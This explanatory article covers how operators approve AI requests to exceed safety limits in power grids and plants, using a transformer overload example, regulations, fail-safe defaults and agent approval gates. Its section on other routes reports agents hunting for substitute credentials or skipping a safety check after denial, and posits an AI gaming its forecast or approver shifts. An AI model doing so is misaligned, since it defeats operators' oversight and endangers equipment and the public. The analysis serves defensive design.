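# Human approval of AI requests to exceed safety limits in critical infrastructure

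## Safety limits and what an AI asks for when it wants to exceed one

Power grids, waterworks and chemical plants operate within safety limits. Engineers work out which pressures, temperatures, loads and doses the equipment and the people around it can take, and the conditions that meet all of these limits make up the plant's safety envelope. Plants spend nearly all their time inside it, but occasionally there is a reason to exceed a limit temporarily. For example, when a pump fails, another pump could run above its limit until the repair crew arrives, or demand for electricity on a hot evening may exceed what a transformer should carry.

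Traditionally, operators themselves have spotted reasons to exceed a safety limit. Where artificial intelligence (AI) helps to plan a plant's operation, the software may find that the cheapest or least disruptive plan crosses a limit. If the software lacks authority to cross that limit, it can send an exceedance request, an automated system's request for permission to operate outside a limit of the safety envelope. The request reaches a person as a consent prompt, a message requesting authorisation before the action happens. The approver is the person with authority to grant or refuse the request.

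Human approval protects the plant only if the approver examines the request, and people approve without examining for several reasons. Danger may be so rare that approving nearly always turns out well. Signals may arrive faster than anyone can handle them, or the approver may have seen the same prompt a hundred times. Some approvers trust the machine, and some work for an organisation that wants them to approve. These causes need different remedies, since reducing the number of prompts does little for an approver whose manager punishes refusals. Designers can use refusal by default, where a request fails unless an authorised person actively grants it. This prevents silence or broken equipment from counting as approval, but it does not stop people from approving out of habit, and in some emergencies a refusal does more harm than exceeding the limit would.

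Most of the evidence on how people answer such prompts comes from hospitals, conventional control rooms, transport and computer security. Since 2025, it has also come from AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Very little comes from control rooms that use AI.

### The layers of a controlled plant

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. A substation transformer, which steps voltage down for a town or district, is a good example of the layers.

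The basic controls are closest to the equipment and hold a reading near its target. On a transformer, they switch on cooling fans as the oil warms and adjust the voltage as demand changes. The next layer is the optimiser, software that plans minutes or hours ahead and chooses the targets, such as how much load each transformer carries and when each pump runs. Alarms alert the operator to an abnormal reading while there is still time to act. The last layer is an independent protective shutdown, with its own sensors, logic and switches, which disconnects the equipment when a reading becomes dangerous. Substations use protective relays and circuit breakers for this, while chemical plants use a safety instrumented system. Engineers keep this layer separate so that one fault, such as a bad temperature sensor, cannot both give the optimiser false readings and disable the protection.

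The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) published official guidance on using AI in industrial control systems, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (3 December 2025). Seven other agencies, including the FBI and the British and German cyber security authorities, worked on it with them. The guidance sorts AI uses by the Purdue Model, a widely used scheme that numbers the levels of a plant from 0 (sensors and valves) to 5 (the company's business network).

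Most of the AI at the lower levels is predictive machine learning, which learns patterns from past data. Some modern controllers at level 1 run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a known safe state. At level 2, models check supervisory data for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators. At level 3, they predict maintenance needs and give operators recommendations. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are typically used at levels 4 and 5, often on data exported from the plant. Equipment vendors have also begun to build AI into their devices, such as models that predict changes in grid frequency.

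CISA and ASD's ACSC list these as types of use, without naming plants or giving counts, and their table mixes established applications with potential ones. The European Commission has published similar examples for the electricity sector, including demand forecasts, forecasts of grid imbalance over 15-minute intervals, and warnings of likely outages. In nearly all of these examples, the AI predicts or recommends and something else acts. An AI that schedules a substation and asks to exceed a limit goes a step further than predicting or recommending.

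In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that US infrastructure operators are adopting AI for core operations faster than they can guard against the risks. They expect AI to displace human labour gradually, leaving people fewer chances to intervene in real time. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since.

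### A transformer in a heatwave

In this invented example, an AI schedules the load on a substation during a heatwave. One of the substation's transformers is rated to carry 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA) of electrical power. The AI forecasts an early-evening peak and asks to load the transformer to 115 MVA for 45 minutes. The alternative is to cut supply to some customers until the peak passes, reducing the load by 15 MVA, roughly what several thousand homes use with the air conditioning on.

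The limit is there because heat ages the paper insulation around the windings. At a given voltage, the current rises in proportion to the load, and the heat it produces in the windings rises with the square of the current. A 15% overload therefore produces about 32% more heat (1.15 × 1.15 ≈ 1.32). By a common engineering rule, the rate of ageing doubles for about every six degrees Celsius at the hottest point. If the overload made that point 18 degrees hotter, the insulation would age eight times as fast, and the 45 minutes would use up about six hours of its life, which is very little for a machine that lasts decades.

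So approving the request should do little harm if everything goes to plan. But a fan may have failed, the temperature sensor may read low, or demand may still be at 115 MVA after an hour. Moisture in old paper insulation can form gas bubbles at high temperature, and the insulation can then fail suddenly. A large transformer holds tonnes of oil that can burn, and a replacement can take more than a year to arrive.

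Grid companies give equipment more than one rating. A transformer's normal rating is the load it can carry continuously with an ordinary service life. Its emergency rating is higher but has a time limit, and the owner accepts some extra ageing when using it. Engineers calculate both in advance from the outside temperature, the state of the cooling and the load in the preceding hours. The preceding load matters because the windings heat up within minutes, but the oil around them takes hours. A transformer that is still cool when peak demand begins can take an overload that would be unsafe after a full afternoon at 100 MVA. A heatwave reduces the overload it can take, because the transformer is already warmer when the peak begins.

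An approver would therefore first want to know whether the 100 MVA transformer has an emergency rating that covers 115 MVA for 45 minutes in this weather. If it does, the AI is asking to use an allowance that engineers have already studied. If it does not, the approver has a few minutes to judge a risk that nobody has calculated, with the AI's own forecast as the main evidence.

Automatic protection will probably not stop an unsafe overload at 115% of the rating. Overcurrent relays are mainly for short circuits and trip well above that level, and a temperature trip acts only once the windings are already dangerously hot. Between the normal rating and the trip point, safety depends heavily on the approver.

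### Four kinds of request

An AI might ask for something other than temporary permission to exceed a limit, and other kinds of requests require different procedures.

| Request | In the substation | What still guards the equipment | Sensible place for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move inside the envelope | Raise the load from 85 to 95 MVA | The limit, the alarms and the protection | The optimiser, without a prompt |
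| Temporary exceedance | Carry 115 MVA for 45 minutes | The protection, at its usual settings | An approver in the control room, within minutes |
| Permanent change to the limit | Make 115 MVA the new normal rating | The protection, once engineers have rechecked its settings | Engineers, over days or weeks |
| Bypass of a protective function | Disable the temperature trip until the peak has passed | Whatever other protection remains | A separate, stricter procedure outside the optimiser's interface |

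These categories can overlap. If the AI asks for 115 MVA every evening of a hot July and the approver agrees every time, the transformer in effect has a new limit, but no engineer has done the study that a new limit needs. Designers cause a different problem when they also route actions within the limits to the approver, who then sees dozens of harmless requests for every one that matters.

A temporary exceedance can also lead to a request for a bypass. Suppose that 115 MVA this evening would heat the windings to their trip temperature after half an hour. If the approver agrees to 45 minutes and leaves the protection in place, the transformer will disconnect in the middle of the peak. Unless neighbouring equipment can pick up the load, all 115 MVA will lose power instead of 15. The next request might well be to disable the trip. A usable prompt would therefore show how far the plan stays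 from the trip point, and would not let the approver grant a bypass with the same click.

Security is another reason for that separation. CISA and ASD's ACSC list "safety-process bypasses" among the main dangers of bringing AI into operational technology. They warn that someone could manipulate an AI's data, model or software to get around functional safety measures. They also mention prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads. A bypass request that looks like the AI's own plan may therefore come from an attacker.

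### Consent prompts, alarms and warnings

All three appear as messages on a control-room screen, sometimes on the same one. An alarm calls for action because something has already gone out of its normal range and will probably get worse if the operator does nothing. A warning gives the operator information. The outage predictor among the Commission's examples sends one to the grid control centre, where the operator may switch loads as a precaution or decide that the prediction is wrong.

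A consent prompt concerns an action that has not happened yet. If refusal is the default, the action will not happen unless the approver agrees. Ignoring the prompt therefore refuses the request, which is often acceptable, whereas an operator who ignores an alarm has failed. Designers can instead make approval the default, so that the request goes through when a timer runs out. The approver then has to act to stop it, as an operator has to act on an alarm.

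Mixing the three causes two problems. Operators learn to clear alarms promptly, so they may well clear a request in the alarm list just as quickly. A message that only informs can also take the place of real consent. Many devices have soft limits, which a user may exceed after acknowledging a warning, unlike hard limits, which nobody can exceed from the ordinary interface. The acknowledgement shows that the warning appeared on the screen, but not that anyone weighed 45 minutes of overload against the loss of supply to several thousand homes.

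There is far more research on alarms and warnings than on consent prompts in industrial plants, so much of what follows about exceedance requests relies on the alarm and warning research. Those findings apply most safely where the human task is similar (noticing, reading, judging under time pressure) and least safely to the question of what silence means.

### What official texts require

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They also advise owners to limit AI's active control of operational technology without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where an AI does change control logic, they recommend building in points at which a person intervenes, triggered by safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes in the plant's state. In the transformer example,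 the 100 MVA limit would be such a threshold. The agencies also recommend setting thresholds for falling back to non-AI systems when the AI's output is no longer good enough, and logging the AI's decisions under its own identity, separate from those of people and other machines.

Under that last sentence, a language model could still draft the explanation that an approver reads, which raises some of the harder problems. The guidance is also strongest on slow decisions. Its worked example is a fictional system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and for passive systems like this the agencies suggest feeding the recommendations into the plant's existing process for managing changes. A request prompted by a heatwave that needs an answer within minutes will not fit into that process. The agencies leave the owner to decide how to design the intervention point and what should happen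 if nobody answers. They also state that the guidance is entirely voluntary.

The European Union has binding rules, but they do not apply yet. Its AI Act of 2024 treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, water, gas or heating, in road traffic or in critical digital infrastructure. Duties for such systems were due to apply in August 2026, but in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Systems already in service by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private grid company that installs its scheduler in November 2027 and leaves the design alone could stay outside the rules indefinitely.

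When the duties do apply, the important one for approvers is human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the Act's text as of 27 July 2026, the people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar, and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article does not require a person to approve an action beforehand. It requires confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. Since oversight measures must match the system's risks and autonomy, a provider could choose a consent prompt as one of them.

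It is hard to say whether the transformer scheduler would count as high-risk. The 2026 amendments exclude AI that serves only non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, and a provider might well describe a scheduler that way. But the exclusion does not cover any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, which is based on draft guidelines, places demand forecasting outside the rules because separate systems handle the core safety functions. It treats an AI that detects anomalies as in scope if it supports decisions on power load distribution, grid stability or shutdown, but as out of scope if it detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check. These two uses are hard to tell apart. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes the draft guidelines as a "narrow gateway"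 to high-risk status.

A scheduler that proposes loads above the rating looks closer to the load-distribution example than to a demand forecast. If it did count as a safety component, its provider would struggle to claim the Act's exemption for systems that only do preparatory work for a human decision. A proposal such as "115 MVA for 45 minutes" is a specific recommendation, and according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a system that produces one plays a decisive role in the decision and does not qualify for that exemption.

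In the United States, Montana has a law on AI that controls critical infrastructure, but it requires little. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), whoever deploys such a system must write a reasonable risk management policy, and may do so after deployment. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. The original bill was stronger. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that legislators removed a duty to be able to disable the AI's control and revert to human control within a reasonable time. The bill's title, as listed in the Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker*, still includes the phrase "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure". The Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) leave another gap by exempting technology that gives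 information or recommendations in natural language, if it has an acceptable use policy against unlawful content. A language model that advises operators could fall under that exemption.

California came closer to requiring a consent prompt. Senate Bill 833, whose text and history appear on GovBuddy's *SB 833* page, would have made state agencies that run critical infrastructure ensure that a human "reviews and approves any plan or action" of an AI before execution. It would not have covered private power companies. If an agency's own oversight staff found prior approval substantially disruptive, the agency could instead review the AI's actions periodically. Staff might use this exception during a heatwave, with only minutes to decide. The state Senate passed the bill 36 to 0, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote it. An Assembly committee held the bill on 13 August 2026,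 six weeks after its compliance deadline for agencies, and it did not become law.

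## Refusal by default and how to build it

The official texts leave open what should happen when an AI asks to exceed a limit and nobody answers. Under refusal by default, the AI can exceed the limit only with a valid grant. A grant is valid if an authorised person has actively agreed to that specific request, the agreement has reached the equipment that enforces the limit, and it has not expired. Otherwise the limit stands, even if the approver pressed "approve" a minute late or on a screen that had lost its connection.

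Refusal by default comes from computer security. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *Protection of Computer Information*, listed eight principles for protecting data on shared computers. Under "fail-safe defaults", which they credited to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, a system should deny access by default and define the conditions that permit it, rather than allow access by default and define the exceptions.

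Their argument depends on what happens when the designer makes a mistake. If a list of permitted users has an error in it, the system will probably shut out someone who should get in, and that person will complain. An error in a list of banned users lets in someone who should be kept out, and nobody may notice. Similarly, suppose an engineer adds a second transformer to a substation and forgets to enter its limit. A scheduler that may do anything not forbidden can load the new transformer without any limit, and nobody may notice the omission until something fails. A scheduler that needs permission cannot use the transformer at all, so someone will ask why on the first day.

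Saltzer and Schroeder considered a mistaken refusal safe because people would detect it quickly. But during a heatwave, people might detect it only when their electricity goes out. Refusal by default therefore needs a fallback that engineers have worked out beforehand.

### Why a preselected "No" is not enough

Many programs show a dialogue box with "No" preselected, so that pressing Enter refuses the request. This does not guarantee refusal by default, because a designer could still have the request go ahead if nobody responds within 60 seconds. It also does not prevent someone from approving the request with a single reflexive click on "Yes".

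Even when refusal is the default, an operator can still approve a request by reflex, but the designer can limit what that approval permits. The system can reject any request that breaks a hard limit without giving the operator the option to approve it. Approvals can also expire after a set time, such as 45 minutes, so that a careless one does not stay in force for months.

### The transformer request, step by step

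In the invented example of the 100 MVA transformer, the AI forecasts at 17:50 that the load will pass 100 MVA at 18:10 and stay near 115 MVA for 45 minutes. The owner lets an approver waive the 100 MVA limit for a short time, but has set a hard limit of 125 MVA because its engineers think gas bubbles could form in the insulation above that load.

The limit check runs on a small, separate controller between the AI and the switches. The AI can send it plans and requests but cannot change its limits, its program or its clock. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended keeping such mechanisms small enough to inspect line by line, because normal use does not reveal errors that open unwanted access paths. The controller also needs its own measurements. US offshore oil and gas rules prohibit control and safety devices on new installations from sharing sensing points (*General platform operations*, Code of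 Federal Regulations).

The measurements also matter because a transformer carries whatever its customers draw, unlike a pump, which runs at the speed its controls set. If customers draw more than 100 MVA, the transformer exceeds its limit without anyone doing anything. Refusing the request therefore means disconnecting something, and the controller must be able to do that without the AI.

If the AI asks for 130 MVA, above the hard limit, the controller rejects the request without showing it to anyone, so the approver does not have to resist a persuasive explanation ten minutes before a blackout. But a hard limit also blocks the exceptional case in which crossing it would be right. In medicine, researchers ended a trial early because its near-hard stops on prescriptions had delayed treatment that patients needed.

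A request for 115 MVA does go to the approver, provided it is complete:

| Field | What the AI submits |
|---|---|
| Value | 115 MVA, against a limit of 100 MVA |
| Duration | 18:10 to 18:55 |
| Reason | Evening peak, with no spare capacity on neighbouring transformers |
| Predicted consequence | About six hours of insulation life, with the windings staying below their trip temperature |
| Fallback | Disconnect 15 MVA of customers in a rotation that spares hospitals |

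The controller adds the deadline to the request, along with its own readings of load, oil temperature and fan status, so that the approver doesn't have to rely on the AI's account alone. The deadline leaves enough time to disconnect customers if the request isn't approved. If disconnecting them takes five minutes and the load will pass the limit at 18:10, the approver has until 18:05. A request sent at 17:50 leaves 15 minutes to examine it, and one sent at 18:03 leaves two. The AI should therefore ask as soon as its forecast shows a problem, and the log should record how much time each request allowed.

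If no answer has arrived by 18:05, the AI carries out the fallback. If the AI fails to start it, the controller does so instead. A timeout has the same effect on the switches as a refusal, but the two call for different follow-up. Several timeouts in a week suggest that the approver is overloaded or not receiving the prompts, while several refusals suggest that the AI is asking for things it should not. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for a feature of the company's programming agent Codex, describes a similar distinction, in which the software tells the agent after a timeout that the lack of an answer does not prove the action unsafe.

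If the approver agrees, the grant covers 115 MVA on this transformer from 18:10 to 18:55. The controller enforces the fallback if the load exceeds 115 MVA by more than a small margin for measurement error, or when the grant expires. It should also end the grant early if a fan fails. If the peak lasts longer than forecast, the AI has to submit a new request before the old grant expires. The approver then sees a new prediction, which is needed because the oil is hotter than it was at 18:10. Saltzer and Schroeder were similarly sceptical of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because authority may have changed since.

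*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff who tired of frequent prompts from Codex, a programming agent, wrote standing permissions, and that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python". Since a Python program can do almost anything on a computer, that permission removed most of the protection. The equivalent in a control room would be a button marked "approve all overloads this week". Codex also has a much narrower option. If its automated reviewer denies an action and the user disagrees, the user can approve that exact action for one retry, though the reviewer may still refuse it.

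The controller also counts requests. After a refusal, it might block further requests from the AI for the same transformer for 30 minutes, and report a second refusal in one evening to the shift supervisor. Otherwise the AI could keep asking until the approver gave in. The controller has to count all requests to exceed the same limit on the same transformer together, or the AI could restart the count by asking for 114 MVA instead of 115. Operators should be able to lift the block themselves if conditions change.

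Two agent products have such cut-offs. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or after ten within the last 50 reviews. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the thresholds for the company's own programming agent as three in a row or 20 in a session. Claude Code then stops the agent and refers the matter to a person, or ends the process if the agent is running where it cannot ask anyone. In Codex, any answer other than a denial resets the count of consecutive denials, so an agent could avoid that cut-off by mixing in harmless requests. The ten-in-50 rule catches most such mixtures, but an agent denied on every sixth request would never trigger it, because no run of 50 would contain more than nine denials.

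These thresholds suit software that makes hundreds of requests a day. A substation might get three requests a month, so its counts should cover days and weeks. The counts should also include approvals, so that repeated approved overloads prompt the engineers to review the rating.

Finally, the controller logs everything, including requests that no person saw. A useful entry records the request as the approver saw it, the answer, who gave it and how quickly, and how the load and temperature then changed. The log belongs on the controller or another machine where the AI cannot alter it, because, as Saltzer and Schroeder warned, a clever attacker can erase records of tampering stored inside the system. Some organisations would also require a written reason or a second approver, but people can provide both without examining the request.

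### How industry authorises a bypass

Chemical plants and oil platforms have long had procedures for permitting the bypass of a protective function. IEC 61511, the main international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, requires a plant to define the maximum time that such a system may stay in bypass for repair or testing while the process keeps running. The plant must also provide compensating measures, which are other ways of keeping the process safe in the meantime. The standard's operating clauses, quoted in Schneider Electric's *Bypasses by any name are risky. Time for a rethink?*, set operating limits for those measures, including a limit on duration.

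The time limits come from a reliability calculation, Ed Marszal explains on the podcast of Kenexis, the safety consultancy he heads. Engineers calculate how likely a safety function is to fail when the plant needs it, and they assume a maximum repair time, commonly 72 hours. Marszal, who has worked on the US committee for these systems since 1994, says this figure became the custom because a device that fails at 5:30 on a Friday afternoon can then wait for Monday's day shift.

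The limit matters because 72 hours of bypass leaves the function unavailable for about 0.8% of the 8,760 hours in a year. If the plant's risk target allows the function to fail on at most 1% of the occasions when it is needed, that bypass uses up most of the allowance unless something else protects the plant.

Where there is no spare device, a person usually stands in for the bypassed one. Marszal says this person needs to know which measurement to watch, at what value to act and what to do. The plant must also consider whether anyone could realistically act in time. He recommends handling each bypass through management of change, the procedure plants use to review modifications before making them. Someone describes the bypass and its duration, assesses the risk and lists the compensating measures. Instrument engineers, operations staff and managers may then each have to approve it. Kenexis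 sells software for this procedure.

The US offshore rules are stricter about reasons. Operators may bypass a safety device only for start-up, maintenance or testing, and may take only the minimum number out of service. They must flag each one visibly, and someone must monitor the bypassed function until it is working again. On computer-controlled platforms, that person needs a control station where they can override the bypass and shut down production. Operators may not bypass a device to keep production going. A similar rule for substations would prohibit disabling the temperature trip "until the peak has passed", no matter who approved the request.

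A bypass can outlast its permit. In Marszal's procedure, the software emails people when a bypass has overrun, but protection stays off until someone restores it. For start-up, *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, from the industry body the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), recommends a timer that automatically returns the interlock to full operation. It also advises plants to re-evaluate permits that run for many hours, in case conditions have changed.

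Automatically restoring a bypassed interlock may shut the plant down if its sensor is still out for repair. A temporary overload doesn't carry this risk because the transformer's protection stays on throughout, so the permission can end when the controller's clock reaches 18:55. Bypass procedures are otherwise a good model for exceedance requests, but several departments cannot sign a form in 15 minutes. Engineers therefore have to do most of the review in advance, when they set the hard limit, the emergency ratings and the fallback.

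### Soft and hard limits on infusion pumps

Hospitals have far more data than power companies on what people do at a limit. An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a rate a nurse programs. Many pumps check the dose against a drug library, a list of limits the hospital has chosen. If the dose breaks a soft limit, the nurse can confirm it and carry on, but if it breaks a hard limit, the nurse must enter a different dose or stop using the library. *Types and Frequency of Infusion Pump Alarms and Infusion-Interruption to Infusion-Recovery Times* (Waterson and Bedner, 2019) says hard limits are for doses that would be toxic or likely to harm the patient.

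*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions recorded at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. The pumps had both kinds of limit and also warned nurses about unusually large changes to a running infusion's rate.

| Type of alert | Alerts per 100 infusions | Override rate | Share of reprogramming events |
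|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 2.5 | Override impossible | 68.0% |
| Soft limit | 10.6 | 92.9% | 18.9% |
| Large rate change | 20.3 | 97.8% | 13.1% |

Hard limits were the rarest type of alert, yet they accounted for about two-thirds of the times an alert led to reprogramming. Part of this contrast comes from how the study defines reprogramming, so the figures alone do not show that hard limits work and soft limits fail. The study counts every attempt to pass a hard limit as a reprogramming event, because the pump does not let the infusion continue as programmed. The reprogramming rate for hard limits is therefore 100%, even if the nurse then left the library and gave the same dose without any limits.

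Nurses could choose how to respond to soft-limit alerts, and they changed the infusion after about 80,600 of the 1.26 million, or roughly one in 16. It is unknown whether they should have done so more often, because the data include neither the drugs nor the nurses' reasons, and many of the doses may have been right for the patient. The study also could not determine how much harm the alerts prevented. All seven authors work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps, and the data come from a single pump platform.

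A smaller study by hospital researchers gives better evidence that hard limits catch real errors. Melton, Timmons and colleagues (2019), in *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, examined three years of records from a US intensive care unit for newborns. The pumps stopped 160 attempts to exceed a hard maximum, some at many times the permitted dose. The researchers reviewed 20 of these and found 15 true discrepancies. The other five may have been nurses running the pump fast to fill the tubing before treatment. Nurses overrode 79% of the alerts at soft maximums. The remaining alerts led them to cancel or reprogram 2,093 infusions, many more than the hard limits stopped, though probably less dangerous ones.

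Both studies also recorded how often nurses worked outside the library, where no dose limits apply. The share was about 4% of infusions in Souza and colleagues' data and between 11% and 16% a year in the newborn unit. In Waterson and Bedner's sample of European pumps, it was about a third. Not all of this was evasion, since the newborn unit's library lacked many of the fluids that nurses needed. But a hard limit stops only people who use the system that enforces it, and they are more likely to work outside a system that does not meet their needs.

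The override rates are weaker evidence about approvers in control rooms. A nurse who overrides a soft limit is confirming her own decision about a patient she can see, whereas an approver is deciding on an AI's exceedance request and may have less information about the reasons for it than the AI has. This difference could make approvers more careful than the nurses or more inclined to go along, and the pump data cannot show which. The data do indicate that requiring an acknowledgement from the party that wants to go ahead stops few actions, so designers should never let an AI confirm its own request.

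### How AI agent products sort actions

Programming agents run commands on a user's computer, and their makers have had to decide which commands need permission. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, which it calls an approval gate. The software first blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, then allows anything on a list of low-risk ones, and refers everything else to a person. The designer chooses what goes on each list based on whether an action can be undone and how much damage it could do. Actions the designer didn't anticipate therefore go to a person, in keeping with the principle of fail-safe defaults.

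According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks its rules in the order deny, ask, allow, so a narrow permission cannot make an exception to a broad prohibition. If a company blocks all commands to its cloud provider, a rule allowing one harmless command has no effect. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes similar sorting for internet access. Codex can reach destinations the company expects it to need, cannot reach those the company has blocked, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

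In the substation, the forbidden list would include a load of 130 MVA and bypassing the temperature trip. Whether an action can be undone is harder to judge there than in software. Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent edit files within a project without a check, partly because programmers keep earlier versions and can review the changes. A substation operator can reduce an overload within minutes but cannot restore aged insulation or undo a fire. Anthropic cautions that automatic mode is no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

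The sorting offers little protection if the agent can alter it. In Claude Code, the program enforces the rules, not the language model, so instructions to the model do not change what the program allows. A sandbox, which confines the agent to a restricted area of the computer, is a stronger barrier. According to the University of Vermont's guidance for Claude Code users, the operating system enforces the sandbox, so the boundary holds whatever a command does. The separate controller in the substation serves the same purpose.

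### Other routes to the same result

A refusal blocks one action, but the AI still has the goal that led to the request. Trębacz and colleagues note that an agent optimised to complete its task is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. In one incident logged by Anthropic, an agent that lacked the right credentials for a task searched the computer for others that might work. In another, an agent failed a safety check before deploying software and tried again with an option that skips the check.

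Both companies address this in the message that the agent receives after a denial. OpenAI's message forbids the agent to pursue the same outcome through a workaround, and requires it to either find a materially safer path or stop and ask the user. In an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI, the automated reviewer examined 720 of 10,000 actions and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. A refusal can therefore improve the plan, if the alternative really is safer.

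But these messages are instructions, which work only if the model follows them. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that safeguards a user can deliberately bypass are useful against mistakes but have little value as protection. OpenAI's reviewer examines only requests to cross the sandbox boundary. An agent that hid its intentions could stay inside the sandbox, where the reviewer would not see its actions, or submit a request that looked harmless.

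After a refusal at 18:00, the substation's AI would have some legitimate options, such as moving load to a neighbouring transformer with spare capacity. It might also find bad options, like moving the load to an old transformer whose limit nobody has entered in the controller, lowering its forecast so that the plan appears to need no permission, or waiting for the shift change at 18:30 to ask a different approver. Steps it had queued in expectation of approval might still run. The title of Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task* (2026) raises the same concern about stop commands.

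Most of these routes close if the limits apply to the equipment instead of to particular commands. The controller then compares the measured load on every transformer with that transformer's limit, regardless of the plan or forecast the AI has submitted, and treats any transformer without a listed limit as unavailable. It records each refusal against the transformer so that the next shift's approver sees it, and cancels any queued step that depended on approval. The AI can still look for other ways to maintain supply, but they must pass the same check.

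## When refusing is the more dangerous choice

A controller that blocks other ways to exceed a limit enforces every refusal, including mistaken ones. The argument for refusal by default rests on three premises: the safety envelope is safe, the losses from staying inside it are bounded, and the approver can add information that the AI lacks. If all three hold, an unanswered request should be refused, because refusing causes a known and tolerable loss, exceeding the limit might cause a far greater one, and the only person who could have judged that risk has not reviewed the request.

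Each premise can be false. A limit is often a cautious estimate. MRO's *Understanding the Requirements of FERC Order 881*, a guide from a US grid reliability organisation, explains that power line ratings typically assume worst-case weather and can leave capacity unused. A transformer rated at 100 MVA might carry 115 MVA without harm on a cool evening, but be unsafe at 95 MVA on a hot evening if a fan has failed. Crossing the limit is therefore a reason to look closely, but staying below it does not guarantee safety.

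The approver may also have little to add if they see only the AI's forecast and the controller's readings, which software could compare faster. Waiting for that person delays the decision without improving it. A better-informed approver might know that a repair crew has switched off some of the fans, or that a dialysis clinic is among the customers due to lose power. How sure anyone must be before approving depends on how much harm staying within the safety limits would cause.

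### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the probability that a request is unsafe, given what is known at the time of the decision. Let *U* be the extra harm from approving an unsafe request instead of refusing it, and *D* the extra harm from refusing a safe request instead of approving it. *U* is therefore the damage from the overload minus the harm from the power cut that approval avoided.

Approving causes an average harm of *p* × *U*, and refusing causes an average harm of (1 − *p*) × *D*. Refusing is better when *pU* > (1 − *p*)*D*, or *p* > *D*/(*D* + *U*).

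In the hypothetical substation, a wrong refusal leaves several thousand homes without power for 45 minutes. A wrong approval could destroy the transformer, start an oil fire and leave the district short of capacity for a year. If the harm from a wrong approval is 1,000 times the harm from a wrong refusal (*U* = 1,000*D*), the break-even probability is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

Now suppose engineers trust the temperature trip to disconnect the transformer before it is damaged, so that a wrong approval leads only to a wider power cut. Suppose too that many of the customers facing disconnection are old and ill, and that their homes will overheat within the hour. *U* might then be only 5*D*, which raises the break-even probability to one in six, or 16.7%.

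| Probability that the request is unsafe | Average cost if *U* = 1,000*D* | Average cost if *U* = 5*D* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Approve 0.5*D*, refuse 1.0*D* | Approve 0.0025*D*, refuse 1.0*D* |
| 1% | Approve 10*D*, refuse 0.99*D* | Approve 0.05*D*, refuse 0.99*D* |
| 20% | Approve 200*D*, refuse 0.8*D* | Approve 1.0*D*, refuse 0.8*D* |

When the probability is 1%, a difference in the stakes is enough to change the right decision. The approver's checks can also change it. If *U* = 1,000*D*, the approver should refuse the request at 1% but approve it if the checks lower the probability to 0.05%.

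The default applies to requests that nobody has examined, so the relevant probability is the share of all such requests that are unsafe. When the break-even point is 0.1%, the owner cannot learn from experience whether that share is above or below it, because a substation that gets three requests a month needs almost 28 years to collect 1,000. Refusing is a sensible response to that ignorance when a mistake could burn down a substation. It is much harder to defend when *U* = 5*D*, because blanket refusal is then the better default only if more than one request in six is unsafe.

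### A trial of nearly hard stops on prescriptions

In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested what happens when software refuses a clinician's order. Patients who take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to two groups. When clinicians in one group ordered both drugs, the software blocked the second. In the control group, pharmacists phoned clinicians about the interaction, which was the usual practice.

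Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, calls the block a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could get past it by a deliberately inconvenient method. According to *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011), they could either call the pharmacist or state in the alert window that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia.

The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57.2% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 control-group orders that would have triggered an alert. The effect declined after the first three months, but the groups still differed at the end.

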